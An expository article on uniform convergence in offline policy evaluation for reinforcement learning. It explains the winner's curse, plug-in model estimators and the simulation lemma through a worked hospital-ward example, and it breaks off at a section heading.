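# Evaluating every policy at once from logged data: uniform convergence in offline policy evaluation

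## Logged episodes, policies and the number of episodes needed

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule, called a policy, would perform, using only data that a different policy produced. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action brings a reward and also changes the situation for the next decision. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a new treatment policy would be better than its current one. Trying the new policy on patients may be unsafe, but the hospital already has years of records from the current policy.

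Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the settings of this kind. People are part of the environment in all three. Patients and students are hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that learns by experimenting can do harm before it has learned much.

Often there are many candidate policies, or a program that searches for a good one. The estimates then need to be accurate for every candidate at the same time, which statisticians call uniform convergence. Uniform convergence has long been a standard tool in the theory of classification. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) was the first systematic study of it for policies that act over many steps.

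### Episodes, policies and values

The usual model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. An episode lasts H steps and starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step, the system is in one of S states, the policy picks one of A actions, and the system returns a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The rest of the model consists of the transition probabilities P_t(s′|s,a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s at step t, and the average rewards r_t(s,a).

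The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the step. This is demanding in medicine, because the state has to contain everything in a patient's history that still matters.

The example is an invented hospital ward where each patient stays for H = 10 days. Each morning, the patient is in one of S = 20 conditions and receives one of A = 5 treatments. The reward is a daily score from 0 to 1.

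A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state at every step. It can assign one treatment to a condition on day 2 and another to the same condition on day 9. A deterministic policy always assigns a single action, so it is a table of H × S entries with A options each. There are therefore A^(HS) deterministic policies (Wang, 2021, *Uniform OPE and Near-Optimal Offline Learning*). For the ward, that is 5^200, or about 6 × 10^139. There are infinitely many randomised policies, because their probabilities can vary continuously.

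The value v^π is the expected total reward of an episode in which π acts. On the ward it lies between 0 and 10. Sometimes we also need V_t^π(s), the expected total reward from step t to the end of the episode if the state at step t is s and π acts from then on.

There is a second way to write the value, and most of the theory runs on it. Let d_t^π(s,a) be the probability that an episode under π is in state s and takes action a at step t. These visiting probabilities sum to 1 at each step. They follow from one another day by day: take today's probabilities, push them through the transition probabilities to get tomorrow's conditions, then let the policy split each condition among treatments. The value is then

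v^π = Σ_t Σ_(s,a) d_t^π(s,a) · r_t(s,a).

The average reward for a given state-action pair at a given step is the same under every policy. Policies differ only in how often they visit each pair at each step, and someone who knew the transition probabilities could compute those frequencies for any policy without running it.

### The log, and two things to do with it

The logging policy, μ, is the policy that ran while the data were collected. The data set holds n episodes, each a full sequence of states, actions and rewards from the first step to the last. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning (2022)* uses the standard assumption that the episodes are independent draws from the same process under the same policy. Steps within an episode are not independent, because a patient's condition on Tuesday depends on their condition on Monday, so the sample size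 in the theory is the number of episodes. The ward's log covers 10,000 patient-days but has only 1,000 independent samples, one per episode.

Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that historical data may come from several sources, and that some papers specify only the distribution of the data, without a logging policy μ. They still use a single logging policy because it makes the mismatch between μ and the policy under study explicit. The analyst cannot change μ and, in their setting, need not know its probabilities.

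Such a log can be used for two tasks, evaluation and learning. The aim of evaluation is to compute an estimate v̂^π within ε of the true value v^π of a given target policy π. The aim of learning is to find a policy whose value is at most ε below the best achievable. Yin and colleagues give examples from practice. Traders learn a strategy from past data, then evaluate it, which they call backtesting, before investing money in it. Doctors who want to assess a rule of thumb for treatment need only evaluation.

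### One classifier, then a whole class

The model for guarantees about such estimates comes from supervised learning, where the bookkeeping is much simpler. Take a classifier h that labels images as cat or no cat. Its true error rate, err(h), is the probability that it mislabels a fresh image. Its observed error rate on n labelled images is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation:

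P( |observed error − err(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solve for ε, as lecture notes by Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed error rate is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. The University of Wisconsin's *Some Statistical Learning Theory* tabulates the slightly narrower one-sided version at δ = 0.05. The margin is 0.39 for 10 examples, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Precision is expensive: a margin half as wide takes four times as much data. The same notes warn that the inequality does not apply to a classifier that somebody picked with the help of the training data.

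To cover several classifiers, the standard step is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It needs no independence, which is fortunate, since classifiers tested on the same images tend to go wrong together. In the course notes of the University of British Columbia the step takes the form of a budget: split the total failure probability among the classifiers, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with its small share, and add up. For a class of M classifiers, the derivation in lecture notes from the University of Washington gives a margin of

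√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M at once.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of M, so it rises slowly as the class gets larger. For a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05, one classifier needs 185 examples, a class of 500 needs 496, and a class of a million needs 876. Even a class of 5^200 classifiers, as many as the ward has deterministic policies, would need about 16,300.

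Policies are harder to evaluate than classifiers, though. A labelled image can test every classifier in the class, because we can compare each one's answer with the label. A logged patient-day shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened under the other four. Jiang and Xie therefore treat estimating a single candidate's performance, which is trivial for classifiers, as the central difficulty for policies. Infinite classes pose a separate problem, because a fixed total failure probability cannot be divided into infinitely many equal, positive shares.

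### Uniform bounds and episode complexity

Let Π be a class of policies: all of them, or only the deterministic ones, or some smaller set that a hospital would consider. A fixed-policy bound holds with high probability for one policy that somebody names before seeing the data:

for each π in Π, P( |v̂^π − v^π| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A uniform bound moves "each" inside the probability:

P( |v̂^π − v^π| ≤ ε for every π in Π ) ≥ 1 − δ.

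The first statement allows the estimate for each policy to be inaccurate on a different set of logs. The second guarantees that the estimates for all policies in the class are accurate at once, except on a single set of logs with total probability at most δ.

The episode complexity of a guarantee is the number of logged episodes n needed for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, as a function of ε, δ, S, A, H and the quality of the data. An upper bound shows that some method succeeds with a given number of episodes, and a lower bound shows that with fewer than a given number, every method in a stated family fails on at least one problem. Authors usually write upper bounds with Õ, which drops constant and logarithmic factors, and lower bounds with Ω, which drops only constant factors. Matching upper and lower bounds determine the episode complexity up to the dropped factors.

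Researchers in neighbouring fields commonly report only the dependence on ε and treat everything else as a constant. Jiang and Xie object to this in reinforcement learning, because one of the "constants" can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Papers also differ in how they scale ε. The ward's target is ε = 0.1 on a total reward that can reach 10, so the tolerated error is 1% of the range. Some papers instead state the error as a fraction of the largest possible total. Episode counts grow with 1/ε², so converting between the two conventions changes a count by a factor of H², which is 100 for the ward.

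### Minimum coverage

The quality of the data enters through one number. Minimum coverage, d_m, is the smallest non-zero probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair. In the setting of Yin and colleagues in 2020, the minimum runs over steps as well as over states and actions:

d_m = the smallest d_t^μ(s,a) > 0, over all t, s and a.

Ignoring the zeros is justified only if the logging policy reaches every state that some policy could reach and, for a guarantee about all policies, takes every action there. Otherwise the class contains policies that rely on a treatment nobody ever gave to patients in that condition, and no amount of logged data would show how it works. As Wang remarks, the analyst doesn't control the logging policy, so the theory has to assume this coverage.

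If all S × A state-action pairs are reachable at some step, their probabilities at that step sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(SA). For the ward this limit is 0.01, reached only if all pairs are equally likely. If the ward's d_m is 0.005, half the limit, the rarest combination of condition, treatment and day appears about once in 200 episodes on average. There is a 37% chance that it never appears in a log of 200 episodes. In a log of 1,000, it is expected to appear five times, and the chance that it never appears falls to 0.7%.

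The value of d_m is unknown in advance, but *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2021) shows that the logged data is enough to estimate it to within a constant factor.

For the ward, then, S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, d_m = 0.005 and ε = 0.1. Episode counts computed from these values ignore constants and logarithmic factors, including the factor that depends on δ, so they are useful for comparing bounds but not for planning an actual study.

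### Time-varying and fixed dynamics

So far, the transition probabilities P_t have been allowed to differ from step to step. Under these time-varying dynamics, a treatment may work differently on day 1 and day 8, even for patients in the same condition, so only day-8 records help estimate the day-8 probabilities. With fixed dynamics, one set of transition probabilities P applies at every step, so visits to a state-action pair at any step help estimate the same probabilities. The policy may still change from step to step, because the best action with one day left may differ from the best action with nine days left.

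Pooling the days gives more data per unknown, so evaluation should take fewer episodes when the dynamics are fixed. But pooling makes the proofs harder. Yin and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper that records from the same step are conditionally independent because they come from different episodes, whereas pooled records may come from the same episode and depend on one another.

Papers on the two settings also tend to define d_m differently. For fixed dynamics, Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first average each pair's visiting probability over the H steps and then take the smallest non-zero average. This value can be higher or lower than the per-step minimum. If the ward's rarest pair has probability 0.005 on day 1 and 0.0095 on each of the other nine days, its per-step minimum is 0.005 and its average is about 0.009. If a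 pair can occur only on day 1, with probability 0.01, its per-step minimum is 0.01 because zeros are excluded, but its average is 0.001 because the zeros on the other days are included.

Even papers on fixed dynamics don't use d_m consistently. Yin and colleagues keep the per-step minimum, and Yin and Wang return to it when they define the family of problems for their lower bound. One assumption in the 2025 review uses d_m for a minimum over states alone.

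For this reason, rates for time-varying and fixed dynamics are not directly comparable, even when both contain 1/d_m. For example, if d_m is 0.005 and there are 1,000 episodes, defining d_m as a per-step minimum means five expected records of the rarest pair on its rarest day, while defining it as an average means fifty expected records of the rarest pair over the whole stay, all usable for the same estimate.

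## Why a guarantee for one fixed policy fails for a policy chosen from the data

Suppose the ward's doctors write down one treatment policy before anyone opens the log. A fixed-policy bound with δ = 0.05 covers the estimate for that policy. If a program instead searches the log and returns the policy with the highest estimated value, the same margin doesn't apply to that policy, even though it belongs to the class and the bound holds for each policy in the class.

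Suppose the estimate for each of 20 policies is far too high on 5% of possible logs, and these 20 sets of logs don't overlap. Each policy satisfies the fixed-policy bound, but every log inflates the estimate of exactly one policy, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate always selects one whose estimate is wrong. A uniform bound excludes this case because it must hold for all 20 policies on the same log.

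### Where the proof breaks

The fixed-policy proof treats the estimate v̂^π as the average of X_1(π), …, X_n(π), where X_i(π) is episode i's contribution. In the simplest case, π itself ran in a trial, and X_i(π) is the return (total reward) of episode i. If π was chosen in advance, the n terms are independent and each has expectation v^π, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

Let π̂ be the policy that the program picks after reading all n episodes. The term X_1(π̂) depends on the first episode and, through the choice of π̂, on the other n − 1 as well, so the terms are no longer independent. Their expectation also tends to exceed the true value of π̂, because the program is more likely to pick a policy whose episodes happened to go well. For example, suppose two policies both have value 0.5, and we try each once, with a return of 0 or 1. At least one of the returns is 1 with probability 3/4,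 so the higher estimate averages 0.75.

Proofs for multi-step problems have the same difficulty. Their error terms are products of the errors in the estimated transition probabilities and the policy's estimated future value. Yin and colleagues point out that concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's do not apply directly to these products when the policy may depend on the log.

### A thousand equally good policies

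Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true value of 0.5, and each is estimated from its own 400 independent episodes, each returning zero or one. The standard error of each estimate is 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages about 3.24 standard errors, so the highest estimate averages 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.025, or about 0.58, although deploying that policy would return only 0.5 on average.

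Hoeffding's margin for one policy at δ = 0.05 is √(ln 40 / 800), or about 0.068. On average, only about six of the 1,000 estimates miss by more than this, although the bound allows for 50. But about three of those six are too high, and the winner is the highest of them. In about 95% of repetitions at least one estimate exceeds 0.568, so the nominal 95% interval around the winner's estimate misses the true value about 95% of the time.

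The union bound over 1,000 policies widens the margin to √(ln 40,000 / 800), or about 0.115, which does cover a typical winner. With other numbers of policies, and still 400 episodes each, the figures are:

| Number of policies | Average of the best estimate | Margin that covers all policies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.115 |
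| 1,000,000 | 0.62 | 0.148 |

Economists call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in a 2006 paper. In an example from that paper, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85.

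The problem is worse than usual when the policies have equal true values, because noise alone determines which policy is selected. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some numbers affected by a simulation error. The corrected numbers still show the expected disappointment shrinking as the true values move further apart.

As in the example, if an estimator is unbiased for every fixed policy, any bias in the highest estimate is upward. Let π* be the policy with the highest true value in the class. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for π*, which averages v^(π*) over logs, and no policy in the class has a true value above v^(π*). So, on average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the policy that attains it.

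In *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) study importance weighting, which reweights logged returns by how much more or less likely the target policy was than the logging policy to take the logged actions. They prove that if the policy with the highest estimate is chosen, its estimate is too high on average unless the same policy would have the highest estimate whatever the log. Even one small step that adjusts a policy's parameters towards a higher estimate makes the estimate too high on average, as long as the direction of the step varies with the data. They also construct environments in which the chosen policy's estimated return is arbitrarily large while its true return is close to zero.

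For a finite policy class with bounded importance weights, a union bound shows that the bias vanishes as the number of episodes grows. Ying and colleagues conclude from an upper bound on the bias that more episodes alone cannot eliminate it, but an upper bound can stay above zero while the bias itself vanishes. Their conclusion is more reasonable in practice, where policy classes are often huge and logs small.

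### When all the policies share one log

In offline evaluation, the 1,000 estimates would come from one log instead of 1,000 separate trials, so their errors would be correlated. A patient who does well by chance raises the estimate of every policy that would have chosen the treatment that patient received. An error shared equally by all the estimates doesn't change which one is highest. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.75, the part of the error that differs between policies has half the original standard error, and the highest estimate averages 0.54 instead of 0.58. If the 1,000 policies are identical, the bias disappears. The margin of 0.115 is valid in all these cases, because the union bound doesn't require independence, but it is wider than necessary.

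Sharing a log also lets an analyst add candidate policies without collecting more episodes, which is less welcome. Testing 1,000 policies in separate trials took 400,000 episodes, whereas an analyst can use the same log to evaluate one policy or 5^200.

On the ward, for instance, suppose the treatments affect neither a patient's daily score nor the next day's condition. Suppose also that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly, and that the log of 1,000 episodes contains 10 records of every combination of condition, treatment and day. If daily scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average score has a standard error of 0.095. For each condition on each day, the program picks the treatment with the highest average score out of five. That highest average is too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, or 0.11 points. Over ten days, the program overestimates the value of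 its chosen policy by about 1.1 points on a scale of 10. Picking the best treatment in each of the 200 cells gives the same result as comparing all 5^200 policies one by one.

### From accurate estimates to a good choice

A policy can be a good choice even when its estimated value is too high. In the example with 1,000 equal policies, the winner's estimate was 0.08 too high, but choosing it lost nothing because every policy had the same value. A learner needs a limit on how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one available, and a uniform bound provides that limit.

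Let π* be the policy with the highest true value in the class Π, and π̂* the empirically best policy, the one with the highest estimate. Let Δ be the largest error |v̂^π − v^π| over all policies in Π. The loss from choosing π̂* is v^(π*) − v^(π̂*). Adding and subtracting the two estimates splits it into three parts:

v^(π*) − v^(π̂*) = [v^(π*) − v̂^(π*)] + [v̂^(π*) − v̂^(π̂*)] + [v̂^(π̂*) − v^(π̂*)].

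The first bracket is an evaluation error, the one for π*, so it is at most Δ. The second is at most zero, because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂*. The third is the evaluation error for π̂*, again at most Δ. Hence

v^(π*) − v^(π̂*) ≤ 2Δ.

Yin and colleagues use this inequality to derive a result about learning from one about evaluation. The factor of two cannot be improved in general. If the best policy has value 0.6 but is estimated at 0.5, and another has value 0.4 but is estimated at just above 0.5, then choosing the policy with the higher estimate loses 0.2, even though each estimate is off by only about 0.1.

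A fixed-policy bound is enough for the first bracket because π*, although unknown, does not depend on the log. Only the third bracket needs a uniform bound, since it involves a policy chosen from the data. With the 1,000 policies, using the fixed-policy margin for the first bracket and the uniform margin for the third limits the loss to 0.068 + 0.115 = 0.183, with a total failure probability of up to 10%. Using the uniform margin for both gives a limit of 0.230, with a failure probability of up to 5%.

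Search programs often return a policy whose estimated value is slightly below the highest estimate. If the gap is at most ε_opt, the second bracket is at most ε_opt instead of zero, and the loss is at most 2Δ + ε_opt. This bound holds whatever search method is used. For the ward, a uniform error Δ of 0.045 and an optimisation error ε_opt of 0.01 keep the loss to at most 0.1. Reducing Δ requires data from more patients, while reducing ε_opt requires only more computing time.

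A uniform bound has a second use, which involves no optimisation. If the estimate for every policy in the class is within Δ of that policy's true value, so is the estimate for whatever policy the hospital ends up with. This holds even if the doctors run a program, dislike the result, change three treatments by hand after studying the log, and run it again. Yin and colleagues mention policies from several common training methods, including ones that reward curiosity or diversity, for which there may be no proof of good performance. The guarantee requires that the class was fixed before anyone saw the data, that the final policy belongs to it, and that the value estimate comes from the estimator the bound covers.

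### How large the bias is in practice

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured the gap using data from a real experiment. About 680,000 customers of a US pharmacy chain were randomly assigned to receive one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. On 474,667 of the records, the researchers trained random forests, models that average many decision trees, to predict the effect of each message on each person. Their policy then gave each person the message with the highest predicted effect. The forests predicted that this policy would raise the vaccination rate by 20%, a statistically significant gain. Importance weighting on the other 203,429 records gave an estimated gain of 3.5%, which was not significant.

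That second estimate is noisy despite the large sample. Only about 4.5% of people happened to receive the message the policy would have sent them, so the estimate uses the outcomes of roughly 9,000 people.

Bastani and colleagues also note that statistical corrections for the winner's curse adjust the estimate but don't change which policy is chosen. Their method chooses a policy partly by how likely it is to pass a later significance test, and it found one with a similar gain of 3.5% that did pass. Pessimism, which picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, also changes which policy is chosen.

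In a second study, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined how common the problem is. They searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions instead of recorded outcomes, and 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

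To see what this practice can produce, they simulated the placement of refugees in 43 US locations. They matched the simulation to a 2018 study by Kirk Bansak and colleagues, but built it so that no feasible assignment could raise expected employment. Both the person and the location affected the chance of finding work, but no location suited some people better than others. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones, and evaluated the assignments 250 times. With boosted trees, the kind of model used in the 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Importance weighting was right on average, but too noisy to be useful with 1,000 people and 43 locations.

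The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists but, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, not that the published gains are false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-evaluating the original assignments with methods that use recorded outcomes. The observed employment rate was 33.7%. The estimated gain from better matching was 13.2 percentage points with the original model, 14.2 with importance weighting, and 9.6 with a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with reweighted prediction errors.

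Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. They plausibly attribute this to their models pulling extreme predictions towards the average, which can offset the optimism. The point estimates support their conclusion, but the 95% interval around the doubly robust estimate runs from −4.5 to 23.6 points. Pooling the smallest locations gives an interval of 1.4 to 27.7, which excludes zero. The data therefore suggest a real gain, but the intervals are too wide to rule out that the model overstated it by several points.

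### Setting part of the log aside

An alternative to uniform bounds is to choose the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on the rest. Jiang and Xie describe this as the direct counterpart of ordinary practice in supervised learning. Because the held-out episodes played no part in the choice, the policy can be treated as fixed when it is evaluated on them, and a fixed-policy bound applies.

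Choosing a policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other half can give a tighter bound on that policy's value than a uniform bound does. If 200 of the 400 returns for each of the 1,000 policies are held out, the margin for the chosen policy on the held-out half is 0.096, compared with a uniform margin of 0.115 on all 400.

However, the held-out half does not show whether a better policy was available. Suppose one of the 1,000 policies is worth 0.6 and the other 999 are worth 0.5. Searching with all 400 returns per policy finds the better one about three times in four, but searching with 200 finds it only about one time in three. In the remaining cases, the held-out estimate for the chosen policy will be close to 0.5, which is correct but gives no sign that the search missed the better one. The guarantee also weakens, because with 200 returns the uniform margin is 0.163, which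 raises the limit on the loss from 0.230 to 0.326.

Splitting the log also leaves fewer rare records in each part. On the ward, the rarest combination of condition, treatment and day had a 0.7% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 episodes. For half the log, the chance is 8%. Some methods need more than two parts. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Sidford and colleagues that draws new independent samples in every round and cannot reuse the old ones, and they list avoiding such splitting as one benefit of a uniform bound. If an analyst sees a disappointing result on the held-out episodes and goes back to choose another policy, those episodes become part of the selection and are no longer independent of the chosen policy.

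Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested rules that treat a fixed share of a population, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li learned each rule and evaluated it with a doubly robust estimator on the same data. In eight synthetic or partly synthetic settings with known effects, the estimates were too high by 6% to 39% of the true value. Li found no such overestimation in three datasets from randomised trials.

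Training the outcome model on separate records, a common precaution, increased the bias by 16% to 36% in the eight settings when the rule was left unchanged. The rule had selected people whose recorded outcomes were high by chance. A model trained on those same records partly fits this chance excess, so the correction for its prediction errors is small. A model trained on separate records predicts ordinary outcomes for these people, and the correction then adds the full excess back to the estimate.

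Learning the rule itself on separate records reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. But each part of the data then yields a slightly different rule, so the estimate describes the learning procedure rather than the single rule the organisation would deploy after training on all the data. Also, seven of the eight settings use the same set of people with different simulated outcomes, so they are less varied than eight separate datasets would be.

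Using separate samples for each step does not remove bias if the evaluation model is biased. Bastani and colleagues allow for four separate samples: one to train the model for choosing, one to choose, one to train the model for evaluating, and one to evaluate. Let R(x,t) be the evaluation model's average error for a person with characteristics x under treatment t. The bias of the estimated value is the average of R over the treatments that the policy assigns. Separation removes this bias if R averages zero over repeated samples for every person and treatment, but not if R errs in the same direction in every sample.

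One of their examples uses a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data with evenly spread doses, and the average squared error is only about 0.003. Because the fitted line keeps rising, it predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second sample gives the same line and repeats the error.

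Their other example has the right kind of model but too little data from location A, one of two locations. Nearly every refugee went to location B, so an analyst cannot tell whether a personal trait affects employment everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to stabilise the fit, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that people with a low value of the trait would do better in A. The predicted gain from sending them there is about 0.2b, where b is the size of the trait's effect, but the true gain is zero. Estimates from separate samples again agree, because the regression splits the effect the same way each time.

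The inequality with 2Δ still holds in both examples but is of little use, because Δ includes the error at the dose of 1 or in location A. In the dose example, no amount of data reduces that error. A uniform guarantee therefore needs an estimator whose errors shrink for every policy in the class as the log grows. When the states and actions are few enough to list, a table of observed frequencies and average rewards meets this requirement if the Markov assumption holds and the logging policy covers every state-action pair that the policies in the class can reach.

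## The plug-in estimator and where its error comes from

A table of observed frequencies and average rewards is a fitted model of the process that produced the log. The plug-in estimate of a policy's value is the value the policy would have if this model were correct. Yin and colleagues call the method OPEMA, short for offline policy empirical model approximator.

### Counting, averaging and running the policy

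Let n_t(s,a) be the number of logged episodes with state s and action a at step t, and let n_t(s,a,s′) be the number of these that moved on to state s′. The fitted transition probabilities are

P̂_t(s′|s,a) = n_t(s,a,s′) / n_t(s,a),

and the fitted reward r̂_t(s,a) is the average of the n_t(s,a) recorded rewards. Both are zero if the pair never occurs at that step. The fitted starting probability d̂_1(s) is the share of episodes that start in s. For the ward, the model has 18,000 transition probabilities and 1,000 average rewards.

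The rest is the calculation from the definition of value, with fitted numbers in place of true ones. If d̂_t^π(s,a) is the probability that the target policy visits a pair at step t in the fitted model, the estimate is

v̂^π = Σ_t Σ_(s,a) d̂_t^π(s,a) · r̂_t(s,a).

A case with two conditions and two days is small enough to do by hand. Suppose 100 patients all arrive sick, and each receives treatment X or Y on each day:

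| Day | Condition | Treatment | Patients | Average score | Well the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sick | X | 50 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1 | sick | Y | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 2 | well | X | 30 | 0.9 | – |
| 2 | well | Y | 30 | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | sick | X | 10 | 0.3 | – |
| 2 | sick | Y | 30 | 0.5 | – |

The target policy gives X on day 1. On day 2 it gives X to patients who are well and Y to patients who are still sick. In the fitted model, 80% of patients are well after X, so the estimate is

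0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.02.

The calculation can also be done backwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, start with the future values on the last day, 0.9 for a well patient and 0.5 for a sick one, and use them to work out day 1. This form of the method is called fitted Q-evaluation, and it gives the same result.

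Perhaps only 28 of the 100 patients received what the target policy prescribes on both days, but the plug-in estimate uses many more records than theirs. The average of 0.9 for well patients on X comes from all 30 of them, including those who had Y the day before. The Markov assumption justifies this pooling. If the first treatment had after-effects that the recorded condition didn't capture, the estimate could be wrong no matter how long the log is.

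The analyst can use the same counts to evaluate a policy that starts with Y instead. The estimate is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06. Fitting the model doesn't depend on the target policy, so one model gives an estimate for every policy, and a search program can use it to look for the policy with the highest estimate. The analyst also doesn't need to know the logging policy's probabilities, which are often missing from real records, as Yin and Wang (2020) point out in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*.

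### The same estimate as a weighted average

The plug-in estimate is also an average over the logged patients, with a weight for each patient on each day:

v̂^π = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t [ d̂_t^π(s_t^i) / d̂_t^μ(s_t^i) ] · r̂_t^π(s_t^i).

Here s_t^i is the state of episode i at step t, d̂_t^π(s) is the probability of state s in the fitted model under the target policy, and d̂_t^μ(s) is the share of logged episodes in that state. The last factor, r̂_t^π(s), is the fitted reward in state s, averaged over the target policy's actions.

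In the example, 60% of the logged patients were well on day 2, but the fitted model predicts 80% under the target policy. Each well patient therefore gets a weight of 80/60, or 4/3, and each sick patient a weight of 20/40, or 1/2. The day-2 average is (60 × 4/3 × 0.9 + 40 × 1/2 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.82, and adding 0.2 for day 1 gives 1.02 again.

The plug-in estimator is a form of importance weighting that weights states. Weighting whole trajectories instead multiplies H ratios together, and the variance can grow exponentially with H.

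In 2019, Xie and colleagues proposed an estimator that weighted states in this way but still used the logging probabilities to reweight actions. Its mean squared error was of order H³/n. Yin and Wang replaced the action weights with counts for each state-action pair, which made the estimator identical to the plug-in model and reduced the error to order H²/n. They compared the two estimators in a simulation with two states, two actions and 1,024 episodes. Relative to the policy's value, the older estimator's error grew like √H as the horizon increased, while the plug-in estimator's levelled off.

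The plug-in estimator can do better than simply averaging the returns, even when the target policy itself produced the log. If the policy is randomised, the average return depends partly on which actions happened to come up, whereas the plug-in estimator uses the policy's known probabilities. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, with a randomised policy and 1,000 episodes, the 95% interval was about 0.25 wide for the plug-in estimate and 0.33 for the average return.

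A second task showed no such gain. The policy there came from Q-learning, which normally produces a single action for each state, so its actions probably had no randomness to remove.

### The simulation lemma

The classical bound on the error of a fitted model is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It uses a single measure of the model's accuracy, the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any state-action pair:

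ε_P = max over t, s and a of Σ_(s′) |P̂_t(s′|s,a) − P_t(s′|s,a)|.

Assume for now that the average rewards and the starting distribution are known. For a given state and action at step t, the error in the estimated future value is then

Σ_(s′) [P̂_t(s′|s,a) − P_t(s′|s,a)] · V̂_(t+1)^π(s′) + Σ_(s′) P_t(s′|s,a) · [V̂_(t+1)^π(s′) − V_(t+1)^π(s′)].

The first sum is at most ε_P times the largest possible future value, which is at most H. The second is an average of the errors at step t + 1, so it is no larger than the largest of them. Each step back from the end therefore adds at most H·ε_P, and over the whole episode

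|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ H²·ε_P.

How large is ε_P? The rarest pair has about n·d_m records, so by Hoeffding's inequality each fitted probability is off by at most order 1/√(n·d_m). Adding up S such errors gives S/√(n·d_m), and the error in the value is at most of order H²S/√(n·d_m). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives an episode complexity of

H⁴S² / (d_m ε²).

For the ward, that is 10⁴ × 400 / (0.005 × 0.01), or 80 billion episodes.

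The bound H²·ε_P doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for all policies at once. Yin and colleagues point out that the simulation lemma was therefore already a uniform bound. It is no tighter for a single policy chosen in advance. They also blame the lemma for the common belief that plug-in models are wasteful because they have so many transition probabilities to estimate.

One factor of S is easy to remove. The S probabilities for a pair sum to 1, so most of them are small, and small probabilities have small sampling errors. Their total error is of order √(S/(n·d_m)), which reduces the episode complexity to H⁴S/(d_m ε²), or 4 billion episodes for the ward.

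*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the other half of the argument, the step from transition errors to value errors. The original bound can exceed the largest possible value. In the ward example, it is 20 when ε_P is 0.2, although no policy can be worth more than 10. The new bound grows less than proportionally with the transition error and is tight, including its constant factors.

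Even a tight bound based only on the size of the model's errors has to allow for the case where they all push the value in the same direction. Errors from random sampling average out to zero and partly cancel, but such a bound doesn't account for this cancellation.

Errors in the average rewards are less serious. They add up over the H steps, but no future value multiplies them, so their total is at most of order H/√(n·d_m), for every policy at once. Keeping it below ε takes about H²/(d_m ε²) episodes, or 2 million for the ward.

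### One error term for each step

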